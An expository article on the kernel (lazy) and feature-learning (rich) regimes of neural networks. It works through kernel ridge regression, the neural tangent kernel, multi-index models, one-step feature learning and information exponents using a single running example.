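# Feature learning and kernel regimes: when a predictor's representation becomes informative before its predictions become accurate

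## Predictors, kernels and the directions that matter

A predictor trained on examples computes features from its input and combines them into an output. In the kernel regime (or lazy regime), the features barely change during training, which only adjusts how much weight each one gets. In feature learning (the rich regime), training changes the features themselves to suit the task. Very wide neural networks can end up in either regime. According to Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, the outcome depends on the relation between the network's width, its learning rate and the scale of its initial weights.

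The distinction bears on whether any kind of trained predictor can show which aspects of the input matter before it predicts well. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, ask whether a predictor can do this with far fewer examples than accurate prediction requires. To make this question precise, we need a definition of "what matters" and a way to count examples.

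### Training data, test error and features

Training data are n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input, written as a list of d numbers, and each y is its label. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) gives an example where the input is a colour picture of 100 × 100 pixels, so d = 30,000, and the label is 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. A learning algorithm turns the pairs into a predictor, a function f that gives an output for any input.

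The test error is the average of (y − f(x))² over new pairs from the same distribution. The pairs must be new because, as Hanada points out, a flexible system can memorize its training pairs and still fail on others. Labels usually contain noise, so even the best possible predictor has some test error. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, subtract this minimum error and call the remainder the excess risk.

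A feature map Φ maps an input to a list of features, and a second, simpler function g maps the features to an output, so that f(x) = g(Φ(x)). A predictor's representation is the set of features, or of input directions, through which it distinguishes inputs, so two inputs that agree on all of them get the same prediction. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) contrasts kernel models, which learn the weights on a fixed map, with deep networks, which also adapt the map to the data. If a fixed map suits the target from the start, no feature learning has taken place under the formal definition in *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026), because the features "are only used".

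### Kernel ridge regression

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs and equals the inner product of their feature lists. For example, when inputs have two coordinates, the kernel (x·x′)² expands to x₁²x₁′² + 2x₁x₂x₁′x₂′ + x₂²x₂′², which is the inner product of the feature list (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) for x with the same list for x′. The "kernel trick" is to compute the kernel directly, without writing out the features. With 100 coordinates and a fourth power, the feature list has millions of entries, but computing the kernel only requires taking the inner product of two 100-number vectors and raising it to the fourth power.

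Kernel ridge regression (KRR) fits the labels by least squares on these features, with a penalty λ times the squared length of the weight vector. Misiakiewicz and Montanari derive the solution, which needs only the kernel:

f(x) = K(x,X) (K(X,X) + λI)⁻¹ y

The column y holds the n training labels. K(X,X) is the n × n table of similarities between every pair of training inputs, and λI adds the penalty λ to each entry on its diagonal. Multiplying y by the inverse of K(X,X) + λI gives one coefficient per training example. K(x,X) is the row of similarities between the new input x and the n training inputs. The prediction is the sum of these similarities, each weighted by the coefficient of its training example.

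The inverse corrects for overlap between examples. Suppose every input has similarity 1 to itself. If there is only one training example, with label y, its coefficient is y/(1 + λ). If that example appears twice, each copy gets y/(2 + λ), so for small λ the two together count for about as much as one did. The penalty λ sets how closely the predictor follows the labels. At λ = 0 it fits every label exactly, provided the table has an inverse, and a larger λ shrinks its predictions towards zero.

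The formula keeps K fixed, so the labels affect the coefficients but not the similarities. A lazily trained network's behaviour matches KRR with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), so the network shares KRR's limits.

The kernel also determines which functions are easy to learn. A feature that takes large values needs only a small weight, which adds little to the penalty. Lavie and colleagues work through a polynomial fit in which this effect makes the procedure use low-degree terms first and higher-degree terms for whatever remains unexplained. Many standard kernels depend on x and x′ only through their inner product. They also favour low-degree functions, but they treat all input directions equally because rotating both inputs together leaves the inner product unchanged.

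### The multi-index model

In many problems a few directions are all that count. The multi-index model makes this exact:

f*(x) = h(Ux)

Here f* is the target, the noise-free function behind the labels. U is an r × d matrix whose rows are orthogonal unit vectors, with r much smaller than d. The link function h can be complicated, but its only inputs are the r numbers in Ux. When r = 1, U has a single row u and the target depends only on the weighted sum u·x, so moving the input at right angles to u doesn't change the target's value.

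The rows of U are not unique. For example, x₁x₂ equals (s² − t²)/2, where s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and t = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, so the function can be written in terms of either (x₁, x₂) or (s, t). Both pairs of directions span the same plane. U could also include extra directions that h ignores, but Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, rule this out by taking the smallest r that works.

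The resulting span is the central subspace. It is the intersection of all subspaces that preserve all the information in x about y, provided the intersection also preserves it. The central mean subspace is defined in the same way, but only for information about the average of y. If the noise grows along a direction that does not affect h, that direction is in the central subspace but not in the central mean subspace. According to *Estimating multi-index models with response-conditional least squares* (2020), the two subspaces coincide when the noise depends on x only through Ux, if at all. The independent noise in the example below meets this condition.

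Finding the subspace makes h easier to learn. For example, when d = 100 and r = 1, knowing u lets us reduce each input from 100 numbers to one, so learning h amounts to fitting a curve to a scatter plot.

### Splitting a function by degree

How much error a partial predictor leaves depends on how the target's variance divides between its simple and its complicated parts. Ordinary powers do not divide it cleanly. For a standard Gaussian variable z, the powers z⁴ and z² are strongly correlated, so "the fourth-degree part" of a function has no clear meaning until one removes from z⁴ everything that lower powers already explain. Doing this degree by degree produces the Hermite polynomials:

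- He₁(z) = z
- He₂(z) = z² − 1
- He₃(z) = z³ − 3z
- He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3

The product of two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero, and the square of Heₖ averages to k! (24 for He₄). Variances therefore add across degrees. For example, z⁴ equals He₄(z) + 6He₂(z) + 3, and its variance is 96, of which 24 comes from degree 4 and 72, or three quarters, comes from degree 2.

When the input has many Gaussian coordinates, the building blocks are products of Hermite polynomials, each in a different coordinate, and the degree of a product is the sum of its factors' degrees. The degree-p component of a function is the part made of blocks of degree exactly p. For any unit vector u, Heₖ(u·x) has only a degree-k component.

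Zhu and colleagues prove their theorems for a different kind of input, in which every coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The square of each coordinate is always 1, so any polynomial reduces to a linear combination of products of distinct coordinates, such as x₁x₄x₇. These products (multilinear monomials) are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the sums of their squared coefficients give the variance at each degree. For instance, the majority vote of three coordinates equals (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2 − x₁x₂x₃/2, which has 3/4 of its variance at degree 1 and 1/4 at degree 3. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) call these sums the function's "weight" at each level. By Parseval's identity, the weights add up to the function's mean square.

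### The running example

One target serves as the example throughout the theory. It comes from the experiments of Zhu and colleagues:

y = He₁(u·x) + He₄(u·x)/√24 + noise

The input has d = 100 coordinates, u is a hidden vector of length 1, and the noise has variance 0.01. The central subspace is the line through u.

With Gaussian inputs, u·x is a standard Gaussian variable, so the linear term has variance 1. He₄ has variance 24, and dividing it by √24 gives that term variance 1 as well. The two terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of the label, including noise, is 1 + 1 + 0.01 = 2.01. Now consider a predictor that has learned only the linear part, f(x) = u·x. Its test error is the variance of the He₄ term plus the noise, 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. This is about half the error of always predicting zero, which is 2.01, while the best possible predictor has error 0.01. Yet the predictor's 100 coefficients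 are exactly the entries of u, so they fully determine the central subspace.

With ±1 inputs the split is only approximate. The linear term still has a variance of exactly 1, but the variance of the second term depends on u. It is 0.94 if all entries of u have the same size and about 0.84 for a typical random u. If u picks out a single coordinate, u·x is always +1 or −1, and He₄ equals −2 at both values, so the second term has zero variance. Zhu and colleagues bound the gap between the two kinds of input by a measure of how much the relevant directions concentrate on a few coordinates.

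### Counting examples in powers of the dimension

Researchers in this area express sample sizes as powers of d. Writing n ≍ dᵖ means that n stays between two constant multiples of dᵖ as d grows. If d = 100 and we ignore the constants, p = 1 means 100 examples, p = 1.5 means 1,000, p = 2 means 10,000 and p = 4 means 100 million. Zhu and colleagues write sample sizes between two whole powers of d as n = d^(p+δ), where 0 < δ < 1.

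Whole powers matter because of the number of monomials at each degree:

| Degree | Multilinear monomials in 100 coordinates | 100 to that power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 100,000,000 |

The count at degree k is roughly dᵏ/k!, which is of order dᵏ if we ignore the constant. (The constant still matters at d = 100, where the two columns differ by a factor of about 25 at degree 4.) A kernel that treats all directions equally has to estimate the coefficients of all the monomials of a given degree, and n labels can determine at most n unknowns. Misiakiewicz and Montanari state the corresponding theorem for inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere. If n lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), KRR learns the best polynomial approximation of degree ℓ "and nothing else".

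In the running example, 1,000 labels are enough to make substantial progress in estimating the 100 coefficients of the linear term, but far too few for the 3.9 million coefficients of degree 4. This shortage is partly due to the method, because the true fourth-degree term contains only 100 unknown numbers, the entries of u, which also appear in the linear term.

Estimating u by itself takes much less data. Bruna and Hsu describe one of the simplest methods, which is to multiply each training input by its label and average the results. For Gaussian inputs and a single relevant direction, the expected value of this average is u times the mean slope of h. In the running example the slope is 1 + 4He₃(u·x)/√24, whose mean is 1, so the average points along u apart from sampling error. The component of that error perpendicular to u has a squared length of about 199/n. The estimate is typically about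 24 degrees from u with 1,000 examples and about 8 degrees with 10,000, whereas a random direction in 100 dimensions is close to 90 degrees away.

The average of label times input reveals u only because of the linear term. The mean slope of He₄ is zero, so without the linear term the average would contain no information about u, however many examples went into it. A low-degree component can therefore reveal a direction on which a much harder component also depends. Zhu and colleagues look for the same information in the gradients of a fitted KRR predictor, using the average gradient outer product (AGOP), rather than in the average of label times input, which is not a predictor.

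## The kernel regime: learning with a fixed representation

Training changes the weights that a neural network's features depend on, whereas KRR keeps its kernel fixed. A lazily trained network still behaves like KRR, and we can see why by looking at how its output responds to small changes in its weights.

### From a network to its tangent kernel

Let f(x; w) be a network's output on input x, where w is the list of all its weights, and let w₀ be the weights before training. For weights near w₀, a first-order expansion gives

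f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. Each entry measures how strongly the output on x responds to a small change in one weight. The expansion is linear in the weights, though not in x, so it is a linear model whose features are the entries of the gradient.

For example, a two-layer network with m neurons computes f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵢσ(bᵢ·x), where σ is each neuron's nonlinear function. Each neuron has one output weight aᵢ, which contributes the feature σ(bᵢ·x)/√m, and d input weights bᵢ, which contribute the d entries of aᵢσ′(bᵢ·x)x/√m. With d = 100 and m = 1,000, the network has 101,000 features.

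The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two such gradients, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w)·∇f(x′; w). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced it and showed that it determines how a network's outputs move during training. Suppose gradient descent takes very small steps to reduce half the sum of squared training errors. The weights then move at the rate −Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ), and by the chain rule the output on any input x moves at the rate

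df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

So an error on training example xᵢ changes the prediction at x in proportion to the similarity K(x, xᵢ). This equation is exact for any differentiable network. But K depends on the current weights, so it generally changes during training.

If K stays constant, we can solve the equation exactly. Provided K(X,X) has an inverse, the training errors shrink to zero and the prediction converges to

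f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the untrained network. When f₀ is zero everywhere, this is the KRR formula with λ = 0. Otherwise the random initial function leaves a remainder in the predictions, which vanishes at the training inputs.

Each eigenvector of K(X,X) is a pattern of errors across the training set, and patterns with larger eigenvalues shrink faster. For 512 images of handwritten digits and a very wide network, Jacot and colleagues measured leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern was almost constant across images, so the error in the network's average output would shrink about 42 times faster than the next pattern. Stopping training early leaves the slow patterns unfitted, which has much the same effect as a regularization penalty.

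Width is one reason K may stay constant. In the two-layer network, K is an average over m neurons with random initial weights, so it approaches a fixed function as m grows. Training also changes each neuron less, because more neurons contribute to the same change in output. Jacot and colleagues proved that in fully connected networks of any fixed depth, the NTK converges to a fixed kernel and stays constant during training as the layers become infinitely wide. When they trained networks for 200 steps, the kernel grew visibly at width 500 and barely changed at width 10,000.

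### Lazy training with a single weight

A model does not need many weights to behave this way. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, trace the behavior to the scale of the model's output instead. They call training "lazy" whenever the model's path stays close to that of its first-order expansion until training stops. The two paths are always close at the beginning, but a network can leave the kernel regime late in training.

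We can see why in a model with one weight. Suppose f(w) = α(w² − 1) is trained from w = 1 towards a target of 1. The initial output is 0 for every α. The gradient of f with respect to w is 2αw, and training ends where w² = 1 + 1/α.

| α | Final weight | Slope at start | Slope at end | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 2 | 2.83 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.049 | 20 | 20.98 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.005 | 200 | 201 | 0.5% |

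When α is large, the output is so sensitive to the weight that a tiny change in the weight reaches the target, and the slope barely changes. The tangent kernel, which here is the square of the slope, doubles when α = 1 but grows by only 1% when α = 100. The first-order expansion is also much more accurate when α = 100. It puts the solution at w = 1.005, where the true output is 1.0025 instead of 1. When α = 1, it puts the solution at w = 1.5, where the true output is 1.25.

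The same reasoning gives a general test. To remove an initial error E, a model with slope s must move its weight by about E/s. If its curvature is c, the slope then changes by about cE/s, which as a fraction of the original slope is

κ = E·c/s²

Chizat and colleagues derive this quantity for models with many weights, with norms in place of the three numbers, and show that training is lazy when κ is much smaller than 1. In the example, E = 1, c = 2α and s = 2α, so κ = 1/(2α), which is 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.005 for α = 100. These values are close to the changes in the table.

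### Choices that lead to the kernel regime

Multiplying a network's output by a large constant makes training lazy, provided the initial output stays near zero. Otherwise the constant would also multiply the initial error. One way to keep the initial output near zero is to initialize the neurons in pairs whose outputs cancel.

Large initial weights can have the same effect. In a two-layer network with the activation function max(z, 0), doubling every weight multiplies the output by four, which is equivalent to increasing α fourfold. Chizat and colleagues tested this with 100-dimensional inputs, labels generated by a three-neuron network, and 1,000 training examples. As they increased the initial weights of a 50-neuron network, its test error rose until it levelled off at the error of the linearized model.

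The effect of width depends on the factor that multiplies the sum over neurons. If we ignore constants, Chizat and colleagues' bound on κ for a network with m neurons and random initial weights is 1/√m + 1/(m × factor). With a factor of 1/√m, the bound is 2/√m, or 0.02 for 10,000 neurons, so wide networks train lazily. With a factor of 1/m, the second term is always 1, so the bound no longer guarantees lazy training, and the neurons can move substantially at any width.

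Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (µP) regimes*, combines these choices into a single scale. The tutorial requires that a wide network's outputs change at a reasonable speed and that every layer contributes. Only one choice then remains, which is how far the hidden activations move. If the change in a hidden layer's whole list of activations has length of order mʳ, then r can range from 0 to 1/2. The list itself has length of order √m, so the relative change is m^(r − 1/2), while the second-order term that the linear expansion ignores is of order m^(2r − 1). For m = 10,000, ignoring constants:

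| r | Relative change in hidden activations | Size of the neglected term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (NTK) | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 1% |
| 1/2 (feature learning) | of order 1 | of order 1 |

Behaviour changes smoothly along this scale at finite width, but at infinite width every r below 1/2 gives the kernel regime. Karkada derives the scale informally from a three-layer linear network, but Yang and Hu had already proved that an infinitely wide network cannot learn features while in the kernel regime.

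Lavie and colleagues note that practical networks often operate far from the kernel limit. Experiments by Chizat and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, support this. A widened version of the image network VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when they forced the training to be lazy. For a ResNet, another standard design, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%.

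Fixing the features reduces accuracy less than these gaps suggest, because the lazy networks trained slowly and had not fitted the data. They reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on their training images. Other methods with fixed features did much better, at up to 84.2%, though still below the ordinary networks.

### What a kernel learns from n examples

By the degree-truncation theorem, KRR with an inner-product kernel and n = d^(p+δ) training examples learns the target's components up to degree p and almost nothing of the higher-degree components. As d grows, the test error approaches the variance of those components plus the noise.

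Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved this for inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere. The penalty λ must be small enough, and the kernel must give some weight to every degree. Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out that KRR never fits a degree the kernel omits, however many examples it has. Zhu and colleagues use the corresponding result for inputs whose coordinates are ±1.

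The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth in the kernel regime. Their random initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating both inputs together leaves their NTK unchanged. On a sphere, such a kernel can depend only on the inner product of the two inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues show that, although the function x₁³ − 3x₁ involves a single coordinate, no such network can predict it better than the best constant until n approaches d³, which is a million examples when d = 100.

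Symmetry makes this unavoidable. The predictor is a weighted sum of the n functions K(x, xᵢ). When d = 100 and the inputs are ±1, the degree-4 parts of these functions span at most n of the 3,921,225 dimensions in the space of degree-4 functions. Because the kernel weights all degree-4 monomials equally and the training inputs are random, this span captures on average at most a fraction n/3,921,225 of the variance of any given degree-4 function. For n = 1,000 that is about 0.03%, even if we choose the n coefficients with full knowledge of the target. A kernel that gave more weight to the direction u could do better, but a symmetric kernel gives u no extra weight, and training on the labels does not change the kernel.

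The exponential kernel K(x, x′) = exp(x·x′/d) shows how KRR divides its effort between degrees. Since every product xᵢxᵢ′ is +1 or −1, the kernel factorizes into

∏ᵢ [cosh(1/d) + xᵢxᵢ′ sinh(1/d)]

Multiplying this out gives every monomial of degree k the same coefficient, about 1/dᵏ. KRR therefore requires a squared weight of about dᵏ for a degree-k component of variance 1. For d = 100, this is 100 for a linear component and 100 million for a degree-4 component.

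These weights matter even when λ = 0. With 1,000 examples, the parts of the kernel above degree 1 add about 0.7 to each diagonal entry of K(X,X) and very little to the other entries, because they nearly cancel for two different inputs, so they act like a penalty of 0.7. KRR then recovers a fraction of roughly n/(n + 0.7dᵏ) of each degree-k coefficient, or 93% for degree 1 and 0.0014% for degree 4. This built-in penalty also helps explain why Ghorbani and colleagues find that KRR can fit its training labels almost exactly and still achieve the best error possible for a kernel method.

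The target in the running example has no components of degree 2 or 3, so the theorem predicts a long plateau. For large d, the test error falls from 2.01 to 1.01 once n is well above d, and stays there until n approaches d⁴. But at d = 100 with 1,000 examples, the test error is somewhat above 1.01, because the unlearned fourth-degree term acts like extra noise in the labels and causes errors in the linear coefficients. The second drop also begins before n reaches d⁴, or 100 million, because there are only 3.9 million monomials of degree 4.

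The theorem is less informative about structured inputs and architectures. A convolutional network, for example, treats neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones, so its kernel is not symmetric under rotation. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that if the inputs lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, the subspace's dimension may matter more than d.

### The argument that these models cannot learn features

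Many researchers conclude that a network in the kernel regime cannot learn features. The LessWrong post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* makes this argument about the NTK and about Gaussian-process (GP) models, which treat a wide untrained network as a random function and condition it on the training data. In the post, feature learning means that neurons come to represent things that matter for the task, such as curves or cats. In the infinite-width limit, the function that each hidden neuron computes does not change during training. A neuron that detects cars would therefore have to exist before training, which is very unlikely for such a complex feature.

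The output can change even when each neuron's activation barely does, because the small changes add up. Suppose the output is the sum of 10,000 activations, each multiplied by an output weight of magnitude about 1, with the total divided by √10,000 = 100. If every activation shifts by only 0.01, but always in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by about 10,000 × 0.01/100 = 1. Jacot and colleagues call the vanishing change in individual activations "somewhat counterintuitive" and point out that the collective effect remains significant.

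A commenter on the post used this collective effect to object that features may be combinations of many activations rather than single neurons, and that some combinations do change. The post's author agreed that a few do, particularly those that follow the output's own gradient, but maintained that almost all others stay fixed and that the tangent kernel does not change in any case. Whether features change therefore depends on how the post defines a feature. The constant kernel supports the argument better than the unchanged neurons do, because the kernel determines what the network can learn easily.

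In the same exchange, the author narrowed a claim about transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task learns a related task from less data. The post originally stated that kernel-regime models cannot do this "at all". The author conceded that training on the first task gives the second a different starting function. This helps only if the two tasks use a feature in nearly the same way. For example, if both depend on whether a picture contains eyes, but eyes raise the output in one task and lower it in the other, the new starting function does harm.

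The author also cited a comparison of ordinary training with kernel regression using the NTK of the same finite network. Kernel regression was less accurate by 0.5 percentage points on handwritten digits, 13 on CIFAR and 18 on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Widening the networks narrowed the gap but did not close it. These results suggest that the kernel describes training less well on harder tasks, but they do not isolate feature learning as the cause.

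### What a constant kernel leaves open

The argument supports the claim that the kernel does not change, but the fitted predictor can still carry information about which directions matter. The predictor is a sum of kernel functions whose coefficients depend on the labels, so it can vary strongly along u and weakly along other directions even though the kernel treats all directions alike. Zhu and colleagues prove that u can be recovered from such a predictor under suitable conditions.

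The degree-truncation theorem does not rule this out either, since it concerns prediction error. In the running example, KRR trained on 1,000 examples has a large test error but still recovers most of the linear term, which reveals u.

Because the kernel is constant, later fitting cannot use this information. Suppose we train on the running example and then use the same kernel on a second task whose target is He₄(u·x) alone. Fitting the second target still takes on the order of d⁴ examples, because the kernel still gives u no more weight than any other direction.

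A kernel predictor is not always informative. If the second task comes first, there is no linear term to learn. With only 1,000 examples and large d, the predictor then captures almost nothing of the target, and its variation across directions comes almost entirely from sampling error.

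## Feature learning: how training changes the representation

In feature learning, training changes the features so that they encode what the model has learned, such as the direction u. Lavie and colleagues describe the effective kernel as evolving towards the target function, which can greatly reduce the data needed when the initial kernel is poorly suited to the task.

### How far the features move

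The rich regime is the upper end of the scale from r = 0 (the NTK limit) to r = 1/2. A network in the NTK regime can be moved along this scale by dividing its output by a constant γ and multiplying its learning rate by γ². Dividing the output makes every gradient γ times smaller, so with the larger learning rate each weight moves γ times as far per step. The output still changes at the same speed as before, because the division cancels the extra movement.

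Karkada shows that setting γ = mʳ gives a network of width m richness r. With 10,000 neurons per layer, γ = 1 gives the NTK regime and γ = 100 gives the rich regime. If we widen the network to a million neurons per layer and leave γ at 100, r falls from 1/2 to 1/3. An experiment that varies the width at fixed γ therefore varies the richness too.

Training goes wrong beyond either end of the scale. Below r = 0, the initial outputs grow with width, and gradient descent takes ever longer to correct them. Above r = 1/2, the updated weights magnify the gradients and training becomes unstable. Karkada saw both failures in a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and they worsened with width. The setting r = 1/2 is called maximal update parameterization (µP) because it gives the largest change in activations that keeps training stable. The default settings of most deep learning software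 are not on the scale, although the instability they cause may only show up in very wide networks.

The richness r determines how far the features move. Whether they move in a useful direction depends on the data, not on r, and the data's influence is visible from the first gradient step.

### One gradient step in a two-layer network

In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) analyse the two-layer network f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵢσ(bᵢ·x) with Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on one direction. The output weights aᵢ are random with size about 1/√m, which keeps the initial output close to zero. They take one gradient step on the input weights bᵢ, then fit new output weights by ridge regression on fresh examples. The number of examples n, the dimension d and the width m grow in proportion.

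Since the initial output is negligible, the error on each example is just its label, and neuron i moves in the direction

aᵢ · (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼσ′(bᵢ·xⱼ)

The slope σ′ is the sum of its mean μ and a part that varies around the mean. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) splits the gradient the same way. The mean contributes aᵢμv, where v = (1/n) Σ yⱼxⱼ is the average of label times input. The varying part contributes little, because a random bᵢ is almost perpendicular to the relevant direction. So all neurons move along the same line, each by an amount proportional to its output weight. The change in the weight matrix is therefore close to rank one, and researchers call it a spike.

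In the running example, v points roughly along u because of the linear term. After one step, the network's features distinguish u from other directions but do not yet reflect the fourth-degree curve.

The learning rate η determines what the network can do with the spike. For example, with m = 10,000 neurons, μ = 1 and v = u, a small step of η = 1 shifts each neuron by about 0.01 along u, while its random initial overlap with u is about 0.1. A large step of η = √m = 100 shifts each neuron by about 1.

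To see the consequence, write s = u·x and let ε be a neuron's shift. Its activation changes from σ(z) to

σ(z + εs) = σ(z) + εsσ′(z) + ½ε²s²σ″(z) + …

The output layer can combine the neurons so that these small changes add up while unrelated variation partly cancels, which strengthens the common signal by a factor of √m. After the small step, the term in s has a strength of about 100 × 0.01 = 1, but the term in s² reaches only 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, so the network has gained practically nothing beyond a linear feature.

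Ba and colleagues prove a precise version of this for odd activation functions. One small step always improves on the untrained features, however few examples there are per dimension, but the resulting predictor cannot beat the best linear predictor, which has a test error of 1.01 in the running example. The improvement shrinks to zero as the width grows relative to the amount of data.

As the step size grows through the intermediate range, higher powers of s appear one after another. The sᵏ term has a strength of about √m·εᵏ, so with 10,000 neurons s² becomes visible when ε reaches 0.1 and s⁴ when it reaches 0.32. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves that a learning rate that grows with the sample size produces several spikes, each corresponding to a particular polynomial feature.

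According to *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024), untrained features act as if they were linear in the input. After a large step, they are fully nonlinear along the spike, but only in that direction. Larger spikes also give lower test error.

*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) gives two ways past the degree limit on fixed inner-product kernels: feature learning, and architectural structure such as locality and weight sharing. Ba and colleagues show that feature learning from a single large gradient step can be enough. When the link function and the activation are both the error function erf, a smooth S-shaped curve, the excess risk falls at least as fast as d/n, while a fixed kernel's risk stays above the variance of the target's nonlinear part.

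This advantage exists only for some combinations of link and activation. The upper bound on the risk is 10τ plus terms that shrink as d/n does, where τ measures how well an average of shifted neurons can reproduce the link. For erf, τ is zero, but in general a network needs more than one training step.

In the running example, a network's features can point exactly along u while its test error remains at least 1.01. This happens when σ is odd, like erf or tanh, and the neurons have no bias terms, because the network then computes an odd function of x. He₄ is even, so no choice of weights can fit any of it.

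### Depth, and a kernel that improves without better predictions

In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin carry out the same one-step analysis for networks with many layers but no nonlinearity. Before training, the kernel at every layer of an infinitely wide network is simply K(x, x′) = x·x′/d. After one step with learning rate η, the kernel table at layer ℓ becomes

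K + (η²c/n²) K y yᵀ K, where c = 1² + 2² + … + ℓ²

The added matrix again has rank one. Writing it out for two inputs shows what it does:

K(x, x′) = (1/d) [x·x′ + k (v·x)(v·x′)], where k = η²c/d

Here v is again the average of label times input. The step makes the kernel more sensitive to differences along v and leaves its sensitivity in perpendicular directions unchanged. The effect grows quickly with depth, because c rises from 1 at the first layer to 14 at the third and 385 at the tenth. With d = 100, η = 1 and v of length 1, the squared distance between two inputs that differ along v grows by 1% at the first layer and becomes almost five times as large at the tenth.

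When Bhandarkar and Hanin apply KRR with this kernel to the same training data, they get the old predictor multiplied by a constant, though one would expect such a kernel to predict better. The constant is greater than 1 whenever the penalty λ is positive, so the learned feature reverses some of the shrinkage that the penalty causes.

Feature learning provably never helps when the target is linear, the inputs are isotropic (spread equally in all directions) and there are fewer examples than dimensions. In this setting, ordinary ridge regression with the penalty λ set to the noise variance has a lower error than any combination of penalty and feature learning. A well-chosen penalty already shrinks the predictor by the right amount, so scaling it back up only amplifies the noise.

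An advantage appears when the inputs vary more along one direction and the target depends on that direction. Suppose there are 0.2 examples per dimension, the noise variance is 1, and the inputs have variance 11 along one direction and 1 along all others. Bhandarkar and Hanin's condition then guarantees a gain if the squared cosine of the angle between this direction and the target's direction is between 0.13 and 0.48. If the variance along this direction were only 1.25, the condition would require a squared cosine above 5.5, which is impossible. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so gains may also occur when it is not met.

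These results are compatible with those of Ba and colleagues, because a linear network cannot use v to fit a curve, and the regression here reuses the labels that produced v. The results here show that a kernel can move clearly towards the target without becoming more accurate than a well-tuned fixed kernel.

### Why a low-degree term makes a direction easy to find

Without a linear term, v averages to zero and the first step contains no information about u. Gradient descent then has to start from the chance overlap between the initial weights and u, which is about 1/√d, or 0.1 when d = 100.

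The information exponent p of a link function is the lowest degree above zero at which its Hermite expansion has a nonzero coefficient. It is 1 for the running example and 4 for He₄ alone. If a neuron's weight vector b has length 1 and overlap q = b·u, the average of Heₖ(u·x)Heₖ(b·x) is k!·qᵏ. The gradient that draws b towards u is the slope of this expression, which is proportional to q^(k−1), so it shrinks faster at higher degrees when the overlap is small. At q = 0.1, the gradient from a linear term is as strong as it is at q = 1, while the gradient from a fourth-degree term is a thousandth of its strength at q = 1. Individual examples are about equally noisy in both cases, so the weaker signal requires smaller steps and many more examples.

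Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, summarize how many examples stochastic gradient descent (SGD) needs when it uses each example once. Finding u takes about d^(p−1) examples, or about d if p is 1 or 2, ignoring logarithmic factors. Once the overlap is substantial, completing the fit takes only about d more. So in the running example, the linear term brings the neurons close to u, where q is near 1 and the fourth-degree term is as easy to follow as the linear one.

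The count also depends on the algorithm, because an algorithm can transform the labels. The generative exponent p* is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. Squaring the label in the case of He₄ alone gives

(He₄/√24)² = 1 + 4He₂ + terms of degree 4 and higher

which has information exponent 2. No transformation gets to 1, because any function of He₄(z) is even in z, so p* = 2. For this target, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the numbers of examples needed to find u are:

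| Method | Growth with d | At d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, each example once | d^(p−1) = d³ | 1,000,000 |
| SGD on a smoothed loss, each example once | d^(p/2) = d² | 10,000 |
| SGD, two steps on each batch | d^(p*−1) = d | 100 |

By comparison, KRR needs on the order of d⁴ examples before it can predict this target.

Taking two steps on the same batch helps because the first step changes the gradient used in the second. A first step on the example (x, y) moves b by about ηyσ′x. The squared length of x is about d, so b·x shifts by about ηdyσ′. The second step multiplies the slope at this shifted point by y, which produces a term in y² of relative size ηd.

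This only works if η is large enough. Tsiolis and colleagues prove that as the learning rate of the first step decreases, the y² term becomes too weak to matter and the count returns to the one set by the information exponent. This may explain why the best known guarantees for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, still depend on p even though gradient flow continually reuses the entire training set. Tsiolis and colleagues also obtain the y² term without reusing examples, by updating the output layer first with a sufficiently large learning rate.

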